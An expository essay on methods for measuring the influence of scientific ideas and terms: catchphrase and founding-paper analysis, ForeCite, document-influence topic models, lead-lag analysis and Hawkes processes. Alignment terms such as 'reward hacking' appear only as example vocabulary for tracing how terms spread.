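"Quantum discord", a measure of how strongly two quantum systems are connected, illustrates the thresholds. The phrase occurred 1,919 times in the pairs, and the model put 1,916 of them in one topic. One paper from 2001 accounted for 2,091 of that topic's 9,742 pairs, or about 21 percent. So "quantum discord" is a catchphrase that refers to the 2001 paper. The procedure yielded 343 physics topics according to the main text (353 according to the supplement), with 497 catchphrases and 880 founding papers.

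Founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one, but the ratio varied widely. It was 8.8 for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation. Meng and colleagues call these figures for individual papers provisional, because their method finds hidden citations for a topic and they had to divide them among its founding papers by a rule of their own. The totals for topics are more reliable. Among papers that cited a founding paper or used a catchphrase for the "AdS/CFT correspondence", a proposed equivalence between theories of gravity and certain quantum theories, 65.8 percent used a catchphrase without citing a founding paper.

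Papers become less likely to cite the source of an idea as the idea becomes widely used. In the 127 topics whose whole history Meng and colleagues could follow, the chance that a paper using the catchphrase also cited a founding paper fell by about 20 percent over twenty years. The chance was much lower for topics that many papers mentioned (a correlation of −0.61), but it was almost unrelated to how many citations a topic had (0.016). Counting citations to the paper that coined a term can therefore understate the term's influence. The ratio of citations to uses will tend to fall as the term becomes common, and someone could misread the fall as a sign that later users owe the paper nothing.

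But a mention without a citation is not always credit to the founding paper. Meng and colleagues link the catchphrase "deep RL", short for deep reinforcement learning, to a 2015 paper in *Nature*, but someone who writes "deep RL" today may mean a whole branch of machine learning and not have that paper in mind. Another catchphrase is "supercooled liquid", whose only founding paper is a computer simulation from 1995, although physicists had been studying supercooled liquids for generations. To check the matching, Meng and colleagues asked two specialists to name the most fundamental paper for the catchphrases of ten topics each, and the algorithm had found the specialist's choice in 18 of the 20 cases. This tests whether the algorithm finds the founding paper, but it can't show that each later use of the phrase alludes to that paper. A mention of "quantum discord" can safely be read as credit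 to its founding paper, but the average of 0.98 also includes phrases for which that inference isn't safe.

### Citing the review instead

Authors who leave out the founding paper often cite a closely related work. For AdS/CFT, hidden citers most often cited a review co-written by the researchers who wrote the founding papers. In three of the four physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60 percent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another paper that cited a founding paper. When they counted these indirect citations too, the twenty-year decline turned into a rise. Scientists were still acknowledging the idea, but increasingly through later work.

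Katherine McCain, who studies citation patterns, had seen something similar in economics. McCain (2011), in *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, traced the term "Nash equilibrium", which describes a situation in a game where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. She gathered almost 5,300 records from 1950 to 2008 that cited one of two papers by the mathematician John Nash, used the phrase, or did both. A search for citations alone would have missed every author who wrote "Nash equilibrium" without a reference. Eponyms are a special case because they credit a person by name even without a citation.

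McCain's other, non-eponymous example is "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for decision-making by people with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. McCain's *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation in a Full-Text Database* used JSTOR, an archive of complete journal articles, and sorted uses of the phrase by whether a reference came with them. Few authors used the phrase in the body of an article with no reference at all. Most of the indirect references were to works that themselves cited Simon, so a reader could get back to him by following one more citation.

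Only about 80 percent of the articles in her sample had the phrase in the body. The other 20 percent contained it only in their reference lists, in the title of something they cited. More than 90 percent of the articles did not have it in the fields of a database record, such as the title, so an ordinary database search would have missed them. Authors were also significantly more likely to use the phrase with no reference in those articles. The 2014 journal article of the same title started from 3,707 articles containing "bounded rationality" or "boundedly rational", and a search of records could miss the great majority of a literature that size. Authors who put a concept in the title or abstract tend to cite its source, so a study of those fields is poorly suited to finding obliteration.

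The propagation score partly solves this problem. Kuhn's sticking factor counts citations to any paper with the phrase in its title or abstract, so a paper that cites such a review instead of the founding paper still counts as having had contact. A paper that uses the phrase but cites nothing relevant still counts as a spark. The score is therefore more reliable than the founding paper's citation count when authors cite later work instead, but it fails in the same way when they cite no relevant work.

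### Who supplied the name

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the founding papers contain the phrases now used to refer to them. In 694 of the 880 papers (78.8 percent), no catchphrase appears in the title or abstract. They infer that the community typically chose the name later.

The figure overstates how many founding papers lack a catchphrase, since authors can introduce a name in the body of a paper and leave it out of the abstract. Meng and colleagues could check the full text of 435 founding papers on arXiv, and 191 of them, about 44 percent, contain no catchphrase anywhere. They put the share at roughly half of all founding papers. This is partly because scientists don't usually name discoveries after themselves, and 26 percent of the founding papers have an eponym among their catchphrases, such as the "Kardar-Parisi-Zhang equation" for how surfaces grow. Another 7 percent have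 the name of an experiment or an observatory.

These are all physics papers famous enough to have a phrase of their own, with an average of 434 explicit citations. Machine learning may differ, because its authors like to name their methods in the title. Even so, the result undermines a common habit in arguments about influence, finding the first paper that contains a term and treating it as the origin of the idea. In perhaps half of these physics cases, that search would miss the founding paper and find the one that named the idea. The naming paper did affect, possibly a great deal, how later authors talked and what they could find by searching, but the influence on what they worked on may have come from a paper that never uses the term.

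### Which paper stands behind a term

The propagation score doesn't identify the source of a phrase, since it treats all carriers alike. King, Downey and Weld (2020), in *High-Precision Extraction of Emerging Concepts from Scientific Literature*, devised a score called ForeCite that does. They assumed that a single paper usually introduces or popularizes a concept, and that later papers using the term cite that paper far more than any other. For a term t and a candidate paper p that contains it, let f(t) be the number of later papers that use the term, and f(t, p) the number of those that also cite p. Then:

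ForeCite(t) = the largest value, over all p, of log(f(t, p) + 1) × f(t, p) ÷ f(t)

The fraction is the share of later papers using the term that cite the candidate. The logarithm favours candidates with many such citations, so that a candidate cited by three out of three papers doesn't score higher than one cited by 600 out of 700. The paper with the largest value is the term's "central paper", and its value is the term's score. King and colleagues considered only candidates with at least three citations and estimated the fraction from a sample of 500 later papers.

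Two phrases illustrate the difference. Of 678 papers using the name of the language model BERT, 603 cite its central paper. Of 415 papers using "unseen class", which means a category that a classifier did not meet in training, only 113 cite the paper most often cited among them. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 5.7 for "BERT" and 1.3 for "unseen class". Papers using "unseen class" often cite one another, so Kuhn's P might well be high for both phrases, but no single paper is the common source for "unseen class".

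King and colleagues ran ForeCite on about 203,000 computer science papers from arXiv and judged a sample of the 1,000 top-ranked phrases. They counted 99 percent as real concepts, against 86 and 81 percent for two older methods based on how densely the papers using a term cite one another. One author judged the phrases, and a second agreed 88 percent of the time in a separate check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. They also found that the central paper had introduced the concept for 95 of the 100 highest-scoring terms.

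That is impressive, but the highest-scoring phrases are the easiest cases. The top five were "fast gradient sign method", "DeepWalk", "BERT", "node2vec" and "region proposal network", which all name particular methods or models and so have an obvious paper to cite. A phrase made of everyday words for something that many systems do is harder, and King and colleagues say only that the central paper "introduced or popularized" the concept. The formula does not distinguish between introducing a concept and popularizing it. In Case A, suppose that the paper that coined the phrase has 167 later carriers and 90 of them cite it. A survey comes out after 17 of those carriers, and 110 of the remaining 150 cite the survey. The coining paper scores 2.4 and the survey 3.5, so ForeCite names the survey. Meng and colleagues found this problem in real data. Twelve founding papers that had won their authors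 a Nobel Prize usually ranked only second or third among the papers linked to their own catchphrase, behind a review or a textbook. Meng and colleagues set aside books and reviews, but ForeCite has no such step.

Fang and Evans applied ForeCite far more widely, to 1,665,729 one- and two-word terms from titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, a database covering many sciences. They accepted the 362,282 terms that scored above 0.5 as concepts. This threshold is low. If the score uses natural logarithms, a term that appears in twelve later papers passes when four of them cite the same work. Raising the threshold to 2 left 19,193 terms.

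For each concept, they compared the top-scoring paper with the earliest paper that contained the term and later received at least three citations from users of the term. In a random sample of ten concepts, the two were the same paper seven times, including for "federated learning", a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. For "quasimap", a term from geometry, the earliest paper has a title about Laumon's resolution, while the top scorer is a different paper with "quasimaps" in its title. For "moving morphable" components, a technique for designing structures, the top scorer is a follow-up to the earliest paper. For "fragrance ingredient", the earliest paper is about testing people for contact allergy and the top scorer is about the criteria of an industry safety programme, and it is doubtful that anyone introduced the concept. It makes sense to report both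 papers, and to read each one when they differ.

Obliteration, in which authors use an idea but stop citing its original source, limits all of these methods. ForeCite's fraction shrinks each time an author uses a term without the reference, so the method can no longer identify the central paper for a thoroughly absorbed idea. Meng and colleagues' topic model never produced "Schrödinger equation" as a catchphrase, even though Schrödinger introduced it in 1926, because citations next to the phrase now go to many more recent papers.

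## Topic models that estimate influence from wording

When authors adopt an idea without citing its source, citation methods tend to miss it, but the idea may still show in their vocabulary. Several teams have built topic models that estimate a document's influence from its wording. The best known needs only the words and dates of the documents. It measures whether a document contains words that soon became more common in its subject, which can happen even if the document didn't influence anyone's work.

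### How a topic model sorts words

Most of these models extend latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. LDA treats documents as if a random process had generated them. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another. The model draws these mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives LDA its name. To produce a word, it picks a topic at random in proportion to the mixture and then a word at random according to that topic's probabilities. It ignores word order.

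Nobody writes like this, but a computer can work backwards from real documents to look for the topics and mixtures that make them most likely. As an example, we can use three invented documents of ten words each.

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| agent | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| policy | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| test | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| training | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| data | 0 | 3 | 1 |

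With two topics, a good fit puts "reward" (40 percent), "agent" (33) and "policy" (27) in topic A, and "test" (40), "training" (33) and "data" (27) in topic B. Document 1 is then all A, Document 2 is all B, and Document 3 is half of each. Document 3 has ten words, so it should contain 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 uses of "reward", and it does.

A person chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterward, usually from the ten or so most likely words in each. These two might be called "reinforcement learning" and "evaluation". The method is attractive for tracing an idea because it assigns a paper that often uses "agent" and "policy" to topic A even if the paper never uses "reward".

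*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) was an early historical use of topic models. It ran LDA on some 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the public archive of computational linguistics. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Hall and his colleagues treated a shift in vocabulary as a sign of a shift in ideas. They hand-picked 36 of the 100 topics from a first run, chose starting words for ten more, and fed all 46 into a second run. Then they averaged each topic's share over the papers of each year.

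Hall and colleagues found that the topic they labeled "probabilistic models" took off around 1988, while topics on meaning and language understanding declined steeply from 1978 to 2001. To see how probability entered the field, they looked up the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on probabilistic models and classification. Six were about speech or had authors who had published on speech recognition, which came out of electrical engineering and had used statistics early. They concluded that speech researchers were an important conduit. They used the topic model to choose the papers, but the evidence of transmission came from the authors' careers.

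Research on applications also seemed to surge near 1990 in their curves. Hall and colleagues traced the surge to a spike in the speech recognition topic from 1989 to 1994, the same years that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a workshop on speech and language whose papers are in the archive. Topic shares therefore depend on what the corpus contains, just as word counts do.

### Topics that change over time

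In plain LDA a topic has the same word probabilities in 1978 as in 2006. The dynamic topic model, which Blei and John Lafferty published in 2006, lets them shift from year to year. Each word w has a score β(t, w) in a topic in year t, and its probability is proportional to exp(β), which I'll call its weight. The next year's score is the old one plus a random step:

β(t+1, w) = β(t, w) + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a small variance. At a variance of 0.005, a value used in later work, a typical step is about 0.07, which changes a word's weight by about 7 percent in a year. The weight of a fashionable new term might triple in a year, which requires a step more than fifteen times as large. The fitted model can follow such a jump if the evidence is strong enough, but tends to smooth it out. Hall and colleagues avoided the dynamic model for this reason.

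### The document influence model

Gerrish and Blei (2010), in *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact*, had the idea of explaining some of those steps by the documents of the year before. They gave each document d an influence score, ℓ(d), and changed the update to:

β(t+1, w) = β(t, w) + exp(−β(t, w)) × Σ n(d, w) ℓ(d) + noise

Here n(d, w) is the number of times document d uses word w, and the sum runs over all the documents of year t. A document with a score of zero has no effect on the topic, while one with a high score raises the topic's weight on every word it contains, and more so for words it repeats. When there are several topics, a document gets a separate score for each, and only its words assigned to a topic count in that topic's sum.

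The factor exp(−β) divides the push by the word's current weight, so the same number of uses raises a rare word's weight by a larger percentage than a common word's. In an invented example, a paper with a score of 0.1 uses "hacking" and "reward" five times each, and their weights in the topic are 2 and 100. The push on "hacking" is 5 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.25, which raises its weight by 28 percent. The push on "reward" is 0.005, which raises its weight by half a percent.

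In practice ℓ is unknown, so the program estimates it by regression, finding which documents' words best account for how the topic changed next. It also pulls all the scores toward zero, so a document gets a high score only with considerable evidence.

In the basic version, a document shifts a topic's wording only in the following year, and the shift then persists because nothing in the model reverses it. Gerrish and Blei also made a version with an "influence envelope", in which a document keeps shifting the wording for W years. They thought it more realistic, but it complicated the fitting and they suspected it was unnecessary. The choice matters quite a bit for tracing terms. If a phrase goes unused for five years and then becomes common, the basic version gives most of the credit to papers that used it just before it became common, and little to the paper that coined it.

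Gerrish and Blei fitted the model to three corpora and compared the scores with citation counts, which the model did not use. The rank correlations below control for date.

| Corpus | Sample | Articles | Influence score vs. citations | Simple word ratio vs. citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology, 1964–2002 | one half | 7,561 | 0.37 (5 topics) | 0.20 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1914–2004 | one seventh | 12,145 | 0.20 (about 5 topics) | 0.20 |
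| *Nature*, 1869–2008 | one tenth | 34,418 | 0.28 (20 topics) | 0.26 |

The last column shows a simple baseline. It divides each word's frequency after a given date by its frequency before that date, and scores a document by the average ratio of its words. It worked best with 200-year windows, which are longer than the span of any of the corpora, so it compared all earlier documents in a corpus with all later ones. The full model did only slightly better than this baseline on two of the three corpora.

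When Gerrish and Blei shuffled the dates and refitted the model, the highest correlation between influence scores and citation counts was 0.018, so the original correlations aren't an artifact of something like document length. The fifth of *Nature* articles with the highest influence scores also received 56 percent of the citations, although Gerrish and Blei could find citation data for only 31 percent of the *Nature* articles. Still, a correlation of 0.28 is weak. The model was meant to find influence that citations miss, so weak agreement could be a good sign, but other evidence is then needed to show that the score tracks influence. Gerrish and Blei left that, including expert judgment, for future work.

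Gerrish and Blei's model ranked a 1993 paper on statistical machine translation, which introduced the widely used "IBM models", 6th in influence among the 7,561 ACL articles. That seems right. The most cited article in the sample ranked 2,569th. It introduced the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text annotated with grammar, and described it in conventional language. Gerrish and Blei say their model was not designed to find that kind of influence. If an alignment group released a test suite for reward hacking that every laboratory went on to use, but described it in ordinary words, its paper could rank just as low.

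The top article in *Nature*, a short 1969 column called "How to be Overtaken by Success", is more worrying. It discusses a bill on funding for postgraduate education in the United States. Gerrish and Blei call it prescient because a 1972 act gave the National Science Foundation explicit responsibility for science education at all levels. But the column reported on hearings already under way, so the debate in Washington could have supplied both its words and those of later articles, whether or not anybody read it. The score can't rule out this obvious common-cause explanation.

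### Authors, journals and undercited papers

In *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (2018), Gerow, Hu and colleagues, including Blei, extended the model so that a document's expected influence score depends on who wrote it, their institution and where it appeared. The model estimates a separate coefficient for each of these in every topic, so having a particular physicist as an author might raise a document's expected score in cosmology but not in optics.

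They started with 509,007 physics abstracts and more than 2 million full-text documents from JSTOR. After dropping papers with sparse information about authors or institutions, they fitted a 37-topic model to 251,382 physics abstracts. After similar filtering and sampling, they fitted a 53-topic model to 428,034 JSTOR articles. On a third corpus, of computational linguistics, the new model's scores correlated with citations at 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the older model, when both used 10 topics. The new scores' correlation with citations was 0.32 in physics and below 0.17 in JSTOR.

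Gerow and colleagues focused mostly on papers whose influence scores and citation counts disagreed. Papers with high influence scores and few citations came disproportionately from scientists who moved between fields. They also included more "sleeping beauties", papers that gather few citations for years and then a sudden burst. An index of this pattern correlated at 0.20 with influence and at only 0.05 with citations. Other papers had many citations but low influence scores, such as a 1939 article on marking turtles for later recognition, which zoologists still cite. In the physics corpus, 54 percent of comments and replies also had high citations and low influence, since people cite a refutation without adopting its vocabulary.

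The findings about technique papers and refutations seem solid and useful to me. The claim that citations undervalue the other group is harder to assess, because it assumes that the influence score is accurate and that citations are distorted. Part of the result about wandering scientists follows from how the measures are defined. In *Supporting Information for Measuring Discursive Influence Across Scholarship*, Gerow and colleagues explain that a paper's influence is summed over topics, so a paper scores highest by shifting several of them, and that an author who works across many topics counts as less persistent by definition.

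The first documents in any corpus also look influential because they are the first in it to use most words. The supplement lists William Duane, a Harvard physicist, as the most influential author in the physics data, in part because he used the word "absorption" four times in one abstract of 1919. Optics would have adopted the word without him. Gerow and colleagues therefore left the early years out of their analyses of individual papers, up to 1942 in physics and 1930 in JSTOR. A corpus of alignment papers covers too few years to do the same. Leaving out early years also only helps with words that were already in use when the corpus began. The first document in the corpus to use a later word still has the same advantage, even if the word was already circulating in blog posts.

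Author effects are a further problem when settling questions of credit. The supplement reports that names and venues account for, on average, no more than about 15 percent of influence in any topic. That share is small, but a paper from a laboratory with a strong record still gets a somewhat higher score than the same paper would from an unknown author.

### Taking a paper out

The definition of influence used here is a difference made to later work, so the most interesting part of Gerow and colleagues' study is their estimate of what later writing would have been like without a given paper. They describe this as simulating future discourse without the document. The calculation goes like this:

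1. Take the fitted topic for some later year.
2. Subtract the paper's words in that topic, multiplied by its influence score in the topic.
3. Measure how far the reduced topic is from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result is the paper's "contribution" to the topic in that year.

This counterfactual subtracts only the paper's effect on the topic's word probabilities inside the model. It leaves the text of every later paper unchanged, including any that would never have been written without the earlier paper.

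Gerow and colleagues call the estimate conservative because it ignores drift, in which a paper's effect on a topic in 1950 would also have changed the topic's starting point for 1951, and so on. Ignoring drift does make the estimate too low, but a second source of error makes it too high. If other authors would have introduced the same words anyway, the topic would have looked much the same without the paper, yet the subtraction attributes the whole difference to the paper.

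Gerow and colleagues' example of the physicist Philip Wallace illustrates the problem. In 1947 he published a theoretical paper on the structure of graphite, including the single layers now called graphene. It got few citations until they spiked in 2004, when experimenters isolated graphene. Gerow and colleagues also found a jump in the paper's contribution to the topic on materials, which they date to 2001. The quantity subtracted for Wallace's paper is the same in every year, so the jump must come from the topic. Physicists writing about materials had started to use words like his. Some had surely read him, but others may have been writing about graphene because they could suddenly make it, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases.

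In the update equation, a topic's words change only because of the previous year's documents or random noise. The equation has no terms for talks, blog posts, products or discoveries, so if a common cause makes "reward hacking" popular one year, the regression will attribute some of the change to papers in the corpus that used those words the year before. Gerow and colleagues also found that contributions last longer than citations, with half-lives of roughly 5 to 10 years compared with 1 to 3. I'm cautious about this result because if a topic can only change slowly, everything in it will look durable.

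James Evans, the sociologist who led the work with Gerow, accurately described the model in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Blinded by the cite* as measuring how much writings influence the later discussion of ideas. In a University of Chicago news release, he added that it could now be used on anything, especially texts that have no system of references. This makes the model appealing for alignment research, much of which appears in blog and forum posts, but nobody can compare its scores for those posts with citations.

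One alternative is to use references as well as wording. *Modeling Scientific Impact with Topical Influence Regression* (Foulds and Smyth, 2013) lets a paper influence only the papers that cite it. The model treats each new paper as an urn of colored balls, with one color per topic. Each cited paper first adds balls to the urn in proportion to its own mixture of topics, and the number it adds is its influence. For example, if a cited paper has an influence of 20 and is 80 percent about evaluation and 20 percent about reinforcement learning, it adds 16 balls of the first color and 4 of the second. The model then chooses a topic for each word by drawing a ball at random, and returns that ball to the urn with another of the same color.

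This approach at least requires some sign of contact. Foulds and Smyth tested it on papers from the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. For 106 papers with three or more references, they compared the references that scored as most and least influential. The two were mentioned unequally often in 45 papers, and 33 of those mentioned the most influential one more often. Authors' citations of their own earlier papers also scored higher than citations of other people's (5.05 against 3.15), which Foulds and Smyth took as a sign that the model works, since authors build on their own work. That may be right, but a researcher who has worked on parsing for ten years will write the next paper about parsing too, whatever the last one said. As with Kuhn and colleagues' propagation score, a shared subject can produce the result without any influence.

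### How much the scores depend on the number of topics

Before using these scores to settle who influenced whom, a researcher would want them to stay stable under slightly different choices. Gerow and colleagues tested this on 10,331 computational linguistics papers, using their own version of the model. Starting the model with different random values changed the influence scores by about 4 percent. Removing a random fifth of the documents changed them more, and the scores from different reduced sets correlated at 0.83 or 0.84.

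The number of topics mattered far more. Correlations between the scores of the same papers under different settings were:

| Compared settings | Correlation of influence scores |
|---|---|
| 5 topics and 10 topics | 0.80 |
| 10 topics and 20 topics | 0.76 |
| 20 topics and 50 topics | 0.61 |
| 75 topics and 100 topics | 0.58 |
| 10 topics and 100 topics | 0.48 |
| 1 topic and 100 topics | 0.26 |

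Even between 75 and 100 topics, one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Gerow and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the number of topics by a principled procedure. They fit a plain model with 500 topics and counted how many of them a reasonable share of the documents used, which gave 37 for physics and 53 for JSTOR. This stops people from picking the number that ranks their favorite paper highest, but it doesn't make the ranking robust to changes in the number of topics. Anyone who claims that a paper shaped the vocabulary of alignment should at least show its rank at 10, 20, 50 and 100 topics.

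### The same work under a new name

Suppose two groups run the same experiment in the same year. One paper calls the failure "reward hacking" and the other calls it "overfitting to the reward", and each uses its name five times. Leaving aside corrections for uncertainty, the raw credit a paper gets for a word in Gerrish and Blei's regression is the number of uses, times the rise in the word's score the next year, divided by the word's weight. If, with invented numbers again, "hacking" has a weight of 2 and its score rises by 0.25, while "overfitting" has a weight of 100 and its score doesn't change, the first paper gets 5 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625 for its word and the second gets nothing. The final score also depends on what other papers that year used the same words, but the paper with the new name has an advantage even though the experiments are identical.

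Even if "overfitting" had risen by the same 0.25, it would have earned the second paper only 0.0125, a fiftieth as much. Because a rare word that catches on counts for far more than a common one that grows at the same rate, the method comes close to rewarding papers just for coining terms.

When Gerow and colleagues ran the older model on the computational linguistics corpus, the paper with the highest influence score was "Q&A: Already a Success?", a very short, humorous piece from 1986 written as questions and answers. The runner-up was an opinion piece from the same year about commercial language interfaces. Gerow and colleagues attributed both scores to the pieces introducing wording that later became common, above all the 2-gram "question answering". The pieces may have led later authors to adopt that wording, but the scores don't depend on whether they did.

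One advantage of topic models over counting a phrase is that they may put "reward hacking" and "overfitting" in the same topic. The topic then provides the list of names for the comparison of old and new names described earlier. If the topic's share stays flat while "hacking" becomes more common within it, that suggests relabeling.

But the program may assemble a bad list of words. In the physics model, the topic that experts labeled "Quantum Computing" extends back to 1920, when its most likely words were "current", "potential", "voltage", "surface" and "charge". The number of topics is fixed for the whole period, so every topic must have an earlier version, and in this case the earlier version was work on electrodes. Gerow and colleagues think this is partly helpful because it forces the model to trace where a topic came from. I worry that it can also produce a smooth transition between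 two largely unrelated subjects, which readers will mistake for real continuity.

*Words Alone*, a critique in the *Journal of Digital Humanities*, shows how hard such a mistake is to spot. It treats some 11,000 nineteenth-century voyages as documents and each day's position as a word, so that one can plot a topic on a map. With 25 topics, the major whaling grounds mostly came out separately. With nine, one topic combined whaling out of Hawaii with the shipping route between England and the eastern United States. Seven of its ten most likely points were on the Atlantic route and none was in the whaling grounds, so anyone labeling it in the usual way would have called it "transatlantic shipping" and missed the whalers. A topic that mixes "reward hacking" with "overfitting" can't be checked on a map, so the practical remedy is to plot the individual words inside the topic as well as its total,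 and to read some of the papers.

Replacing topics with the language-model embeddings that Berkes and Gaetani used would remove the need to choose a number of topics, but the estimates would still be sensitive to wording because embeddings also reflect style.

A paper can also have influence without others adopting the terms it coins. *A computational case study of Günter Blobel's idea of protein topogenesis* follows a 1980 paper in which the biologist Günter Blobel proposed the terms "protein topogenesis" and "topogenic sequence". The study compared which words tended to occur together in papers that cited Blobel and in papers that did not, without using a topic model. Discussions of his paper mostly used the language of his definitions rather than the two terms. By the mid-to-late 1980s that language had reached the wider community, so a count of "protein topogenesis" would have missed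 most of this influence.

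## Who used the term first, and who was exposed to it

Dates alone can refute a claim of influence, because later work cannot influence earlier work. If a laboratory circulated its results in March and the paper that supposedly inspired them came out in June, the claim fails unless somebody at the laboratory had seen a draft. An earlier date is much weaker evidence for influence, since nearly everything written before a given paper had no effect on it. Some studies therefore also identify which researchers had encountered a term and compare their behavior with that of similar researchers who had not.

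### Which community moved first

Lead-lag analysis compares two corpora or groups to see which takes up a term first, and by how long. An early example is *The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines* (Losee, 1995). Losee searched databases of titles and abstracts in mathematics, economics, education, psychology and sociology, and calculated the share of documents containing a given term in each two-year period from 1974. The discipline where the term's growth peaked first was the "donor", and those with later peaks were "borrowers".

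"Chaos" grew fastest in mathematics around 1980 and in education about ten years later. "Nonlinear" also peaked in mathematics around 1980, and in economics about four years later. Losee interpreted the lag as a measure of the intellectual distance between two fields. But "chaos" is also an everyday word, so some of the education papers may have used it to mean disorder in classrooms.

Losee compared growth peaks because he assumed that a term spreads through a limited population. If p_m people might use the term and p_t have used it by time t, the number of new users per year is

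R = (c ÷ p_m) × p_t × (p_m − p_t)

where c sets the speed. Take Losee's illustrative c of 0.6 and an invented population of 1,000. When 100 people have used the term, it gains 54 users a year. At 500 it gains 150, which is the maximum, and at 900 it is back to 54. The peak therefore marks the moment when half the eventual users have taken up the term.

Dating adoption by the year of fastest growth is less sensitive to stray early uses, but it can reverse the order of two communities of different sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 1,000 conference authors uses a phrase in year 0, and one of 50 forum members picks it up in year 3. If use follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.6 per year in both places, it grows fastest around year 9.5 on the forum and around year 11.5 at the conferences. By the growth-peak rule, the forum is the source, although its first user came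 three years later. It is safer to also report the date of the first use and the date of, say, the tenth use by someone other than the coiners.

In 2010 Xiaolin Shi and colleagues applied the lead-lag idea to topics, asking in which of two corpora a topic appears first. This helps when two communities use different names for the same subject, but the answer depends on how the topic model groups words.

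Lead-lag analysis can also compare two names within one corpus. Psychologists called a set of symptoms "minimal brain dysfunction" in the 1970s, "attention deficit disorder" in the 1980s and "attention deficit hyperactivity disorder" from the late 1980s. In Losee's data the second name grew fastest about 1984 and the third about 1990, and each old name declined as the new one rose. Losee suggested that the faster growth of the third name might mean that the concept was "more important" or "more useful". A simpler reading is that the American Psychiatric Association had put the name in its diagnostic manual, which Losee also mentions. Each new name came with a revised view of the disorder, but the curves would look much the same if only the name had changed.

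### Forum posts and arXiv papers

Much alignment writing appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so an obvious use of the method is to compare forum posts with arXiv papers. It would go roughly like this:

1. Collect dated posts and papers, and search the first version of each, because authors revise both and may add a term later.
2. Remove posts that only announce a paper by the same authors. Otherwise one event counts in both corpora.
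3. Compute the term's monthly share in each corpus, and record the first use, the tenth use by outsiders and the growth peak.
4. Repeat all of this for a few dozen ordinary technical terms that have nothing to do with the one under study.

The last step is needed because a post takes days to publish and a paper takes months. Suppose two groups hear a phrase at the same workshop in March. One writes a post in April and the other a paper in October, so the forum leads by six months even though neither group learned the phrase from the other. If the forum also leads by about six months on the unrelated terms, then publishing speed alone would explain a six-month lead for "goal misgeneralization".

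Even a much longer lead would show only where the word appeared first. Losee thought that establishing a causal link between donor and borrower also required analyzing the citations in the borrower's early literature.

### Documents that used a new meaning early

Dates for whole communities don't identify the documents that led a change. In *Follow the Leader*, Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2020) scored individual documents by how early they used a word in a new sense. They computed one set of embeddings from the oldest 500,000 documents in a collection and another from the newest 500,000, then kept the 1,000 words whose closest neighbours had changed most. For each use of these words, they checked whether the old or the new embeddings better predicted the surrounding words. For example, "android" fits the old sense of a robot when it appears near "human-like" and the new sense of Google's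 operating system when it appears near "framework". A document counts as progressive if its best-scoring word fits the new sense better than is usual for documents of the same year.

They applied this to 2.4 million computer science abstracts and 3.9 million American legal opinions. After they controlled for age, length, number of references and other features, the most progressive quarter of abstracts had about twice the expected citations of the least progressive quarter. For legal opinions the factor was 1.6.

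Soni and colleagues did not claim that causation runs only from progressive wording to citations. Useful new vocabulary may attract citations, but papers cited for more basic reasons also shape the language. Their example is latent Dirichlet allocation, whose 2003 paper gave a second meaning to "LDA", previously short for linear discriminant analysis. They think the method succeeded more likely because it was powerful, and that seems right.

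The method has two further weaknesses as a test of influence. First, later documents define a word's "new" sense, and a widely read paper helps shape how those documents use the word, so popularity can make a paper look progressive in hindsight. Second, a paper can be early in a corpus without being the source of a usage. One of the leading documents for "android" is a 2010 paper about the operating system, but later writers would have called the system Android without that paper, because Google had given it the name. An AI company could similarly spread a catchy term through the alignment literature by launching a product or publishing a blog post.

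### The Hawkes process

Papers often cluster in time because one use of a term prompts others. A Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes described in 1971, is a model of events in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. For a term, the expected rate of use at time t is

λ(t) = c + Σ α(p) × exp(−γ × (t − t(p)))

Here c is the base rate, the rate at which the term would be used without the influence of earlier papers. The sum runs over all earlier papers p that used the term, where t(p) is the date of p, α(p) is the boost p gives to the rate when it appears, and γ sets how fast that boost fades.

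In an invented example, a term has a base rate of 2 uses a year. One earlier paper initially raises the rate by 1, and this boost halves every year (γ = 0.69). The expected rate is 3 just after the paper appears, 2.5 after one year and 2.25 after two. If a second paper with an initial boost of 0.5 and the same decay comes out a year after the first, the expected rate at the two-year mark is 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5.

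Over all future years, a boost of 1 directly produces about 1.44 extra uses. If every paper had that boost, each use would produce more than one further use, so the count would grow without limit. In a literature where use of the term is steady, the average boost has to be below 0.69.

A researcher who has only the dates can estimate c and the boosts by finding the values that make the observed sequence most likely. Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, did this for 36,645 papers on computational linguistics from 1990 to 2019. A single word provides far too little evidence about any one paper, so they gave each paper a single boost and estimated it across thousands of words. The result measures a paper's general tendency to use words that others then use more, not its effect on a particular term.

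The study used one list of 3,000 words whose frequency had risen sharply, such as "bert" and "lstm", and another of 2,910 words whose meaning had changed, such as "attention", which took on a technical sense in neural networks around 2015. For the second list, a classifier sorted every use into the old or the new sense, and only uses in the new sense were included in the model. Someone tracing a term's adoption could use the same step to handle changes in its meaning, though the classifier recognises only one old and one new sense for each word.

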